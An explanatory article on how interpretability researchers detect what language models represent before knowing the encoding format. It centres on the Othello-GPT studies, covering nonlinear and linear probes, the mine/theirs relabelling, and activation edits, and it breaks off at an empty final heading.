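# Language-model representations found before their encoding format was understood

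## What does it mean to find information before knowing how it is stored?

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers. Researchers can discover that these numbers hold a piece of information before they discover the form it takes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on move lists from the board game Othello. They then trained a second, smaller network to identify the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. At its best, it got fewer than two squares in a hundred wrong. But the second network was itself made up of many learned weights, and nobody could point to the direction, angle or size in the model's numbers that meant "black disc on E6".

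### Activations and formats

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current chatbots. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words; single moves in the Othello model, which goes by the name Othello-GPT) and keeps one running vector for each token. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Every layer computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

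$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where the attention part (Attn) moves information between tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the vector after that step, and the MLP part transforms each token's vector on its own. The list of numbers at one layer and one token is an activation. Othello-GPT has eight layers and vectors of 512 numbers, so each move in a game leaves behind a list of 512 numbers after every layer.

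There is no particular reason for a single number in a residual-stream vector, such as the 37th, to mean something by itself. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument for word vectors. Multiplying them all by an invertible matrix, and building the inverse into the weights that come next, can change every individual number while leaving the network's behavior exactly the same. It therefore makes sense to look for a pattern across the whole vector.

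An encoding format is the rule that relates the value of a variable to the activations that represent it. Suppose a network represents the season in which a story is set. It could give each season its own direction, with (1,0,0,0) for spring, (0,1,0,0) for summer and so on. It could also store the season as an angle in a plane, with spring at (1,0), summer at (0,1), autumn at (−1,0) and winter at (0,−1). Or it could store the season as a length along one direction, from 1 for spring to 4 for winter.

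The usual instrument for reading such a variable is a probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict the variable from activations while the network itself stays fixed. A linear probe uses one matrix,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

which gives every possible answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. A nonlinear probe has a hidden layer, for instance $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The hidden layer buys real power. "Exactly one of these two quantities is positive" is a pattern that a nonlinear probe can learn and a linear one cannot.

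A linear probe, the simplest kind, can identify the season perfectly whether the seasons are stored as separate directions, angles or lengths. With separate directions, the task is trivial. With angles, the four scores $x$, $y$, $-x$ and $-y$ always pick out the right season. With lengths, season number $k$ can have the score $kx - k^2/2$. At length 3, the scores are 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe correctly picks autumn. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't show which format is used, even in this noiseless toy case with four values.

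### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who reports "finding" a variable inside a network may mean that the information is present, that a particular kind of readout can extract it, that the network uses it, or that they know how it is stored. In practice, some of these can be true when others are not.

Activations carry information about a variable whenever the two are statistically dependent, even if the network hasn't computed that variable. For example, the list of moves in an Othello game determines the board position, so any reversible scrambling of that list also contains enough information to work out the position.

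Whether information is readable depends on the readout. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) uses the retina as an example. The retina's signals contain the identity of the object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear readout could identify the object.

Being able to read a variable from a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines transformers that process nested brackets. Probes could read the depth of nesting, the distance between brackets in the nesting tree, and the most recent bracket still open. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on task performance, but blocking attention to the most recent open bracket severely impaired it. A readable variable may also be a very small part of what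 an activation contains. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe could recover phonetic information from the top layers of a speech model tuned to identify speakers, although phonetic features contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those activations.

Knowing the format means being able to predict what a change to the activation will do. For example, we could add the change from spring to summer to the activation for winter. If the seasons have separate directions, the result is (−1,1,0,1), a tie between summer and winter. If the season is stored as an angle, the result is exactly autumn. If it is stored as a length, the result is 5, which doesn't correspond to any season. This edit distinguishes three formats that the probe could not tell apart.

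Baker and colleagues also distinguish four things, but their list has usefulness for the system's goals in place of knowledge of the format. The difference makes sense because they are describing representations, and whether anyone knows the format is a fact about researchers. The four claims also do not form a sequence in which each requires the one before, since a network can use information that no available probe can read.

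### Editing and searching

Testing use requires an intervention: changing an activation during a run and observing whether the output changes as the proposed format predicts. The simplest version adds a multiple of some vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$. Another erases a direction $w$ by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along it,

$$h' = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

When erasing information doesn't change a network's output, the result is easy to misread. Barez and colleagues warn that the network may hold a second copy of the information or produce the same output in another way. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance from causal role. An edit that changes the output can show that the output depends on a component, but the result can still fit several accounts of what the component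 does.

Both edits presuppose that the researcher has a vector in hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns where to intervene. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, rotates both activations with a matrix $R$, copies some of the rotated coordinates from source to base, and rotates back. In the notation of Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, the edited activation is

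$$h' = R^\top\big[(I-\Pi)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + \Pi\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $\Pi$ keeps the copied coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts $R$ until the swap has the right effect on the output. Suppose a network must repeat a list of letters, the base list is "k d m c" and the source list is "b r a s". If the copied coordinates carry the first letter and nothing else, the network should now print "b d m c". When no rotation achieves this, either the first letter has no linear subspace to itself or the training of $R$ failed.

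Even a successful search reveals little about how the values are arranged inside the subspace. If a model stored the seasons as angles on a circle, for example, DAS could find the right plane without revealing the circular arrangement. Geiger and colleagues were similarly surprised to find that a representation of whether one word entails another decomposes into representations of the two words' identities.

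Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, without using labels. A researcher can then plot the activations along the first few directions. If the model represents the season as an angle, and season accounts for most of the variation, the plot shows four clusters at the corners of a square. If the stories differ more in language or length than in season, the square may appear only in later components, which the researcher may not plot.

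That difficulty is common, because activations probably hold many features at once. A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny model to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a readout for one feature picks up a false signal of about 0.31 when only its neighbour is active at strength 1. That error is tolerable if the features are rarely active together. A space with many dimensions can hold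 far more features this way, since the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. That large language models use superposition is still a hypothesis, though a widely shared one.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard attempt to undo superposition. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. It computes coefficients $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + b)$, rebuilds the activation as $Dz$, and learns by minimising

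$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

where the columns of $D$ are the dictionary and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many of them at once. A sentence about a rainy April in Paris might come out as one entry for rain, one for April and one for Paris. An SAE will describe whatever it meets as a sum of directions, including things whose natural description is something else.

### The linear representation hypothesis

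Most of these tools are based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode features as directions in activation space. If feature $i$ has the value $z_i$ and the direction $a_i$, the activation is the sum $\sum_i z_i a_i$. Lee and colleagues credit a 2024 piece by Smith with distinguishing a weak form of the hypothesis, in which some features are directions, from a strong form, in which all of them are and the network uses no other encoding.

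A representation of the seasons is linear if each season has its own direction, or if the season is stored as a length along one direction. An angle fits the term less clearly. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call such a feature linear in that it lies within a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

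The way networks compute is a good reason to start from this hypothesis. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix before applying a nonlinear function. A neuron with weights $w$ receives $\sum_j z_j (w^\top a_j)$, so if $w^\top a_i$ is 1 and the other products are close to zero, the neuron receives the value of feature $i$ in a single step. If a matrix could not extract features from a format, the network would need an extra layer to decode them. Elhage and colleagues concluded that non-linear formats are generally inefficient for neural networks, though they say they based this on intuition.

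The argument combines two properties that Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*: linear representation (the activation is a sum of feature directions) and linear accessibility (a linear probe can recover each feature's value). Suppose a layer must store $m$ features, of which at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding method is allowed, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ neurons are enough. If the decoding must be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that the requirement grows roughly with $k^2$. Doubling $k$ then requires about four times as many neurons, compared with about twice as many when any decoder is allowed. A network with limited neurons may therefore store features in ways that a linear probe can't recover.

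One reason researchers hope that features are directions is that they could then trace where a feature's value came from. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) point out in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that any linear function of the residual stream splits into one contribution per component, because the stream is the sum of everything the earlier layers wrote into it.

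A single solid exception would refute the strong form of the hypothesis, but almost nothing could refute the weak form, because any feature that isn't a direction can be excluded from the "some". Lee and colleagues propose asking only whether one feature is a direction at one place in one model, on one set of inputs. That seems right, and the individual discoveries were made this way anyway.

### Three different orders of discovery

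Li and colleagues first read the board state from Othello-GPT's activations with a nonlinear probe, while linear probes could hardly read it at all. When they used the nonlinear probe to edit the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board. These results supported the claims that the board information was present, could be read and was used by the model, even though its format was still unknown.

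Researchers could read parts of a model's representation of days and months before they knew its overall shape. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into separate dictionary entries, including some for individual days. Engels and colleagues saw the circular arrangement only after grouping entries with similar directions and plotting what each group reconstructed.

The third case started without a readout. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks to read a list of up to nine tokens and then repeat it. Everything such a network remembers must pass through one vector, the hidden state, as it has no residual stream with a vector for each token. A network that correctly repeats new random lists must therefore store the list in that vector and use it. The smallest networks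 repeated at least 95 per cent of the test lists without a mistake. But when the researchers used a variant of DAS to look for a linear subspace for each position in the list, swapping the contents of those subspaces in the same networks produced the right output about 0 per cent of the time.

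## How was the board found inside Othello-GPT?

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. It starts with two white and two black discs in the centre, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour. All the enclosed discs then flip to that colour. A player who can't flip any discs misses the turn.

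The sample game in the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* begins with Black playing C4, which flips the white disc on D4 to black. White replies with C3, which flips D4 back to white. Othello-GPT would receive only the moves "C4, C3", so D4 would not appear in its input even though the disc there changed colour twice.

The occupied squares are easy to work out from the list of moves, because discs never leave the board. Apart from the four centre squares, which start occupied, a square is occupied if its name is in the list, so occupancy is a linear function of the list. Colour is harder, because a move's effect depends on the other moves. A white disc on C3 flips D4 if D4 is black and E5 is white, but if Black has already flipped E5, the same disc may not flip D4. A linear function would give each move a fixed contribution to the colour of D4, so the full board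 must be a nonlinear function of the moves. If a probe can identify the colours from Othello-GPT's activations, then either the network or the probe has computed them.

### Training on moves alone

Li and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model only memorises which tokens tend to follow which, or also builds a model of the process that produces them. They got the idea of using a board game from Toshniwal and colleagues, who had trained language models on chess games. The moves those models predicted suggested that the models kept track of the board, but nobody had investigated how they represented it internally. Othello has simpler rules than chess but still has far too many possible games to memorise.

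The network was an ordinary GPT-style transformer with eight layers and eight attention heads per layer. It was trained to predict the next move. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and the word vectors started out random. Nothing in the input indicated that C3 and C4 are neighbours, that discs have colours, or that there is a board.

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves, and another on four fifths of a collection of about 140,000 championship games. They tested the models by checking whether the move with the highest predicted probability was legal. That move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time for the synthetic version, 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

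Li and colleagues tested whether the synthetic version had memorised its games. Black has four possible opening moves, C4, D3, E6 and F5, and they made a new set of 20 million training games that left out every game opening with C4, a quarter of the game tree. A network trained on this set still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent on test games it had never seen. Different orders of play can lead to the same position, so some test positions might still have appeared in the training games. Li and colleagues replied that memorising by position would itself require some representation of the position, which is what they were looking for.

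### Reading the squares

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a separate probe to choose between black, white and empty. The input was the activation at the latest move, after one of the eight layers. They did this with linear and nonlinear probes, and for comparison they repeated everything on a network with random weights. These were the percentages of squares that the probes got wrong in positions they had not trained on:

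| Layer | Linear, untrained | Linear, championship | Linear, synthetic | Nonlinear, untrained | Nonlinear, championship | Nonlinear, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 27.1 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 23.7 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 23.6 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 9.4 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 23.6 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
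| 6 | 28.5 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 4.6 |

Across 100 runs of the experiment with different random seeds, the standard deviations were at most 0.1 percentage points, so chance does not explain the gaps.

An error rate of 20 per cent on a choice between three answers is close to what a probe could achieve with almost no information about colour. Averaged over a whole game, slightly more than half the squares are occupied, so a probe that always identified the occupied squares but guessed their colours at random would get about 27 per cent of the squares wrong. The linear probes on the untrained network did about that well. The best linear probe on a trained network got 20.4 per cent wrong, or about 13 squares on a board. Nearly all of those errors were probably about colour, since Nanda and colleagues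 later found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones 98.9 per cent of the time after the first layer's attention step. If so, the best probe had the wrong colour for more than a third of the discs.

The nonlinear probes got only about one square per board wrong at layer 7 of the synthetic version. But these probes have a hidden layer, so they may have computed the board themselves. Melanie Mitchell argues in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the activations might be just a compressed list of moves, from which a sufficiently powerful probe could compute the board. The untrained network provides a partial check. Its activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet nonlinear probes still got a quarter of its squares wrong, hardly better than linear ones. Training had evidently changed the activations so that the colours were much easier to compute. *What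 Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) suggests this sort of comparison as a general test of whether a network has transformed its data in a way that matters for the variable in question.

The error also fell steadily from layer 1 to layer 7, as one would expect if the network works out the board in stages, then rose at layer 8. Probes with larger hidden layers read the board more accurately. Probes of moderate size did best on squares that had changed neither very recently nor many moves earlier.

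Li and colleagues also looked at the probes' own weights for signs of a layout. They took a vector from each square's probe, used PCA to reduce the 64 vectors to three dimensions, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The plot for the trained network looks like a cloth draped over a ball, with the grid of the board still recognisable. In the plot for the untrained network, the grid is jumbled. The recognisable grid may only reflect that neighbouring squares tend to have related contents. The plot shows how the squares are arranged relative to each other, but not how an activation represents "black" or "white" on any one of them.

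### Changing a disc during a run

Probes can't show whether the network uses the board to choose moves. Kenneth Li, the study's first author, explained the next step with a parable in *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (The Gradient, 2023). A crow outside a window can hear two people call out their Othello moves but can't see the board. After a while it starts to call out legal moves too. One of the players then discovers two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. When the other player secretly rearranges the seeds, the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new position.

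The nonlinear probe corresponds to discovering the seeds. The comparison overstates the discovery in one respect, since anyone can see how seeds on a grid represent a board and can move one by hand. Nobody knew what to change in a vector of 512 numbers, so Li and colleagues used the probe to find out.

Normally, training a probe means holding the activation fixed and adjusting the probe's weights until its answer is right. For the intervention, they held the weights fixed and adjusted the activation:

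$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $p(x)$ is the probe's output, $B'$ is the board with one disc changed, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe assigns $B'$ a high probability. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to $x$ would raise the loss fastest, so the formula moves $x$ a step of size $\alpha$ in the opposite direction. This requires only a working probe, so it can be done without knowing the encoding format.

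In the opening of the sample game, for example, Black has played C4, so D4 is black, and White can reply with C3, C5 or E3. Suppose the researcher wants to change D4 to white.

1. Run the network on the move list as far as a chosen layer, say the fifth.
2. Take the activation at the latest move and apply gradient descent until the probe's answer for D4 is "white".
3. Let the network compute the next layer from the edited activation, then edit the result in the same way, and continue like this to the last layer.
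4. Compare the predicted moves with the moves that are legal on the edited board.

With D4 white, C3 is no longer legal because it would not flip anything. C5 and E3 remain legal, and B4, D6 and F4 become legal. If the edit worked, the network should now give high probabilities to those five moves and a low one to C3.

In one example from the study, the probe's output returned to the original colour one layer after a single edit. Activations at earlier moves still carried the old position, and attention could bring it back. After further edits at later layers, the new colour stayed in place. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg add that a transformer may read and write its representation of the board at several layers, so changing the board may require edits at several layers even when probing one layer is enough to read it.

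Choosing the first layer to edit involved a compromise. The earliest layers do not yet represent the board reliably, so editing them can do damage. If the edits start too late, the probe's output changes, but too few layers remain to compute the new legal moves. Starting at layer 5 gave the best results. The researchers also worried that changing one square might disturb the other 63, but adding a penalty for this made no clear improvement.

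They counted a move as predicted if the network gave it a probability above $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the edited board. With five legal moves, the threshold is 10 per cent. Each illegal move above the threshold and each legal move below it counts as one error. The "null intervention" compares predictions from the network without an edit to the legal moves on the edited board. In the D4 example, a perfect player who ignored the edit would make four errors, by including C3 and leaving out B4, D6 and F4.

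Over 1,000 test cases, the average number of errors was 2.23 with the null intervention and 0.22 with the edits. Other published figures differ slightly. The Gradient reports 0.12 with the edits, as do Nanda and colleagues, who list 2.723 with the null intervention. By any of these figures, the edits removed at least 90% of the errors.

A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce, such as boards with two separate blocks of discs. On these boards the errors fell from 1.76 to 0.18. The edited board in the D4 example is a small example of an impossible board, because Black's first move always flips a disc and on that board it flipped none.

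The impossible boards are the most persuasive part of the study. No list of moves leads to such a board, yet after the edit, the later layers correctly predicted which moves would be legal on it. This is hard to explain if the activations hold only a compressed list of moves, because there would be no list for the edit to switch to. The correct predictions also make it unlikely that gradient descent merely satisfied the probe by pushing the activations somewhere meaningless.

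Li and colleagues then used the edits to find which discs a prediction depended on. They changed one occupied square at a time and recorded how far the probability of the predicted move fell. In the synthetic version, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal: the enclosed discs and the player's own disc at the far end of the line. When a move enclosed discs along two lines, changing a disc in one line had little effect, as it should, because the other line still made the move legal. In the championship version, many other squares also mattered, perhaps because whether a move is good depends on more of the board than whether it is legal.

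Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wrote in 2025 that Othello-GPT's model of the board explains only part of its behaviour, and that the network also relies on a variety of brittle heuristics.

### Why the format looked nonlinear

The 2022 study concluded that the representation of the board appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way". This was reasonable given the evidence available. Linear probes had failed at every layer and for both training sets, and adding one hidden layer to the probes cut the lowest error rate from 20.4 to 1.7 per cent. Interventions that used the nonlinear probes also worked, while those that used the linear probes left the predictions further from the edited board than no edit at all.

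Alternatively, the network might store some other variables as directions, and the probe's hidden layer might combine them to work out whether a square was black or white. The successful edits could not rule this out, because gradient descent works backwards through the whole probe, including the hidden layer, so it would change those other variables without anyone knowing what they were. The edits were strong evidence that the network used the information the probe had found, but much weaker evidence about its format.

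Two researchers who had both co-written the 2022 paper on superposition disagreed about which explanation was right. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that the probe was computing the colours from an underlying linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who had also co-written the Othello-GPT study, thought that the network had learned a genuinely nonlinear one. Neel Nanda later reported their discussion, which was independent of his work. He leaned towards a linear format too, but regarded the successful interventions as moderate evidence against it.

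Olah's prediction was right. Linear probes could decode the board almost perfectly once their labels were "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

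## Why did the board become linear once tiles were labelled mine and theirs?

"Mine" means a disc of the player who is about to move, and "theirs" means a disc of the opponent. These labels don't follow the colours. In the sample game, Black's opening move leaves black discs on C4 and D4. White moves next, so both discs are "theirs". White then plays C3, which flips D4 to white. Now Black is about to move, so C4 is "mine" although it is still black, and D4 is still "theirs" although it is now white.

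Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both when tiles are labelled "mine" and "theirs". The first probes instead used the labels "black" and "white", which is how most people picture the board.

### From one neuron to new labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda describes finding the labels in about 20 hours of work. He began by looking for any part of the network he could understand, without a theory about turns. Early on, he noticed that some attention heads drew only on every second move, but he didn't realise then that this was the first clue.

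Nanda made more progress by comparing two games that differed only in their last move, the 30th. C1 was a legal reply in the first game but not in the second. (His write-up numbers the rows from zero, so C1 appears there as C0.) He copied activations from the first run into the second and checked whether the score for C1 recovered. Some of these activations came from single neurons, the hidden units of the MLP, and each layer has 2,048 of them. Copying the activation of one neuron, number 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth of eight, since he also counts layers from zero), restored three quarters of the difference in C1's score.

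He then ran the network on 50 games and took the 30 positions in which this neuron was most active. In some, D2 was white and E3 was black, and in others the colours were swapped. Within a game, the neuron fired on alternate moves, which were the odd moves in some games and the even moves in others. When he reversed the colours on every second move, the positions agreed, with D2 holding an opponent's disc and E3 holding one of the mover's own. If C1 is empty, this arrangement makes it a legal move, because a disc there would enclose D2.

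His notes from the time read "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". The quickest test he could think of was to keep the labels black, white and empty, but train one linear probe on positions where Black is about to play (which he called odd moves) and another on positions where White is (even moves). Both probes were almost perfect. The "black rather than white" direction in one probe was nearly the negative of that direction in the other. Each probe also worked fairly well on the other player's turns if he reversed its answers, though it made more mistakes in the corners.

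Nanda made the task somewhat easier than Li and colleagues had by leaving out games with missed turns and the first and last five moves of each game. The neuron led him to the right labels even though his reading of it was incomplete. Nearly all of its highest activations came from positions with the pattern on C1, D2 and E3, but its activation was negative in many other positions with the same pattern. He suspected that the neuron responded to some further condition.

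### Colour as a product

For a disc on a given square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs. Let $p$ be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the colour of the disc is $c = mp$:

| Whose disc ($m$) | Who moves next ($p$) | Colour ($c$) |
|---|---|---|
| mine (+1) | Black (+1) | black (+1) |
| mine (+1) | White (−1) | white (−1) |
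| theirs (−1) | Black (+1) | white (−1) |
| theirs (−1) | White (−1) | black (+1) |

With $m$ on the horizontal axis and $p$ on the vertical axis, the four cases are the corners of a square. Each colour has two opposite corners, so no straight line separates the black corners from the white ones.

To see why, suppose that an activation holds $m$ along one direction and $p$ along another. A linear probe can then compute any score of the form $am + bp + d$. Suppose one such score is positive for black and negative for white. The scores of the two black corners are $a + b + d$ and $-a - b + d$, which add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be positive. The scores of the two white corners are $a - b + d$ and $-a + b + d$, which also add up to $2d$, so $d$ must be negative as well, and therefore no such score can exist.

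A probe with a hidden layer needs only two hidden units:

$$|m + p| = \mathrm{ReLU}(m + p) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-m - p).$$

The result is 2 for a black disc, 0 for a white one, and 1 for an empty square if $m$ is 0 there, so this one number separates all three possible contents. The function that tells the black corners from the white ones is a form of XOR, or "exclusive or". Nanda guessed that the nonlinear probes of Li and colleagues had learned to compute it. The algebra shows that this method would have worked, but doesn't show that the probes used it.

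The same equation explains why the two probes were nearly negatives of each other. When Black is about to move, $p$ is 1 and colour equals $m$, so the probe learns the direction of $m$. When White is about to move, colour equals $-m$, and the probe learns the opposite direction. A single probe trained on all moves would need one direction half the time and its negative the other half, and the two cancel out. Changing the labels to "mine" and "theirs" leaves the activations unchanged and multiplies each colour $c$ by $p$, which gives $cp = mp^2 = m$.

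If this account is right, the 2022 study was correct that the network's code for black and white is nonlinear. Its mistake was to treat black and white as the variable that the network stores. Nanda and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier ones. They compare the case to a network that computes gravitational forces and has a neuron holding the square of the distance between two objects. We could call this a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. For Othello-GPT, experiments can also inform the choice, because if a direction represents "mine", editing it should have predictable effects.

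### Why the probes for colour scored about 75 per cent

If colour is a product, a linear probe for colour should do about as well as the hypothetical probe described earlier, which identifies the empty squares but assigns colours at random. After $t$ moves, the board has $t + 4$ discs. Averaged over the 59 positions from which the network predicts a move, 34 squares are occupied and 30 are empty. The hypothetical probe would therefore get all 30 empty squares and half of the occupied ones right, which is 47 of the 64 squares, or 73.4 per cent. This figure is calculated from the rules and is not a published result.

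Nanda and colleagues measured accuracies between 74.4 and 75.0 per cent for linear probes with colour labels, except for a lower score at the start of the network. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) measured between 74.9 and 75.8 per cent in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*.

The rules can also account for the last percentage point or two. The player who has just moved has placed a disc and flipped at least one, so tends to have more discs than the opponent. Suppose this lead averages $D$ discs and each move flips $k$ discs. After the next move, the other player leads by $-D + 1 + 2k$. For the average to stay the same, $D$ must be $k + \tfrac{1}{2}$. If a typical move flips two discs, the lead is 2.5, and about 18.25 of the 34 discs are "theirs". A linear probe that can read $p$ could then get 75.4 per cent of the squares right by giving every disc the colour of the player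 who has just moved. With one flip per move, it would get 74.6 per cent.

Li and colleagues' linear probes did better than this, scoring 79.6 per cent at their best layer. The probes may have picked up tendencies of particular squares, which the calculation ignores.

### Testing the new labels

Hazineh and colleagues trained their own eight-layer network on random legal games, then trained linear probes on it with both sets of labels. The table shows the percentage of squares that the probes got right. The last column shows the accuracy of Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes, which used colour labels, converted from their reported error rates.

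| Layer | Linear, black/white | Linear, mine/theirs | Nonlinear, black/white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

Linear probes trained on the mine/theirs labels were more accurate at every layer than nonlinear probes trained on the black/white labels. This makes it hard to argue that the probes were computing the board themselves.

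The figures of Nanda and colleagues for "mine" and "theirs", from the original network, rise from 90.9 to 99.6 per cent. They differ from those in the table by at most 0.1 points at each step. (The headings in their own table put the 90.9 per cent before the first layer. This looks like a slip, since each vector there holds only the latest move and its place in the game.)

A probe can score highly just because much of the board is easy to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a baseline in which no disc ever flips, so every disc keeps the colour it had when a player placed it. Any improvement on this baseline must come from tracking flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99 per cent of the squares right and closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe did no better.

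The same study also examined missed turns, which the list of moves doesn't mark. After a missed turn, the players swap odd- and even-numbered moves, so a network that only counted moves would from then on mislabel its own discs as the opponent's. The network still predicted a legal move in 98.67 per cent of positions after a missed turn, compared with 99.94 per cent of all positions, so it must have some way to detect missed turns from the moves.

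The direction for "mine" also made a much simpler edit possible. Nanda at first tried the crudest version he could think of. If $v$ is the direction from "theirs" to "mine" for a square, scaled to length 1, the edit

$$h' = h - 2\,(h^\top v)\,v$$

reverses the activation's coordinate along $v$ and leaves everything else alone. He applied it once, after a middle layer, and the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. But he tried it on only a handful of positions. In some of them he had to adjust the size of the edit or choose another layer, and the moves that had become legal usually got somewhat lower scores than the others.

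Nanda and colleagues then ran the full test on 1,000 cases. At each layer they added a multiple of the direction for "mine", "theirs" or "empty" to the residual stream:

| Edit | No edit | Gradient edits | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 errors | 0.12 errors | 0.10 errors |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 errors | 0.02 errors |

Adding a vector worked at least as well as gradient descent through a trained probe. Its success is also much better evidence about the format, because adding a vector moves the activation only in the direction the proposed format specifies. The edits had to cover enough layers to work. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may undo the edit.

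### What the directions have in common

A linear probe for the whole board consists of 192 directions, one for each of the three possible contents of each of the 64 squares. As a plain list, these leave out the fact that "mine on C4" and "mine on D4" have something in common. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for a more compact description. Their probe gives each square $s$ a vector $r_s$, and each of the three contents $c$ a vector $f_c$. It turns an activation $h$ into a matrix $B(h)$ by a linear map and computes the score

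$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B(h)\, f_c.$$

For a fixed square and content, this is still a linear function of $h$, so each pair has its own direction, but the directions now share parts. With 52 numbers per square and two per content, the probe still got 99 per cent of the squares right, using 56,582 learned numbers instead of 98,304. An ordinary compression of the linear probe to about the same size reached only 85 per cent. One axis of the three content vectors separated empty from occupied squares, and the other separated "mine" from "theirs".

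The vectors for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors closest to a square's vector belonged to its neighbours on the board. Li and colleagues had found a similar grid in their probes' weights, but it could have arisen simply because neighbouring squares have related contents. To check this, the researchers in the 2026 study trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, made by adding up a random vector for each square and its content in real positions. Distances on the board then explained 24 per cent of the variation in similarity between the square vectors, compared with 54 per cent for Othello-GPT. So the statistics of the game account for some of the grid, but apparently not all of it.

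Edits based on the new probe and edits with the separate directions both brought the errors close to zero. It is therefore hard to distinguish the two descriptions by editing the board, and the researchers don't claim that the network itself keeps separate codes for squares and contents.

### How the network works out whose disc it is

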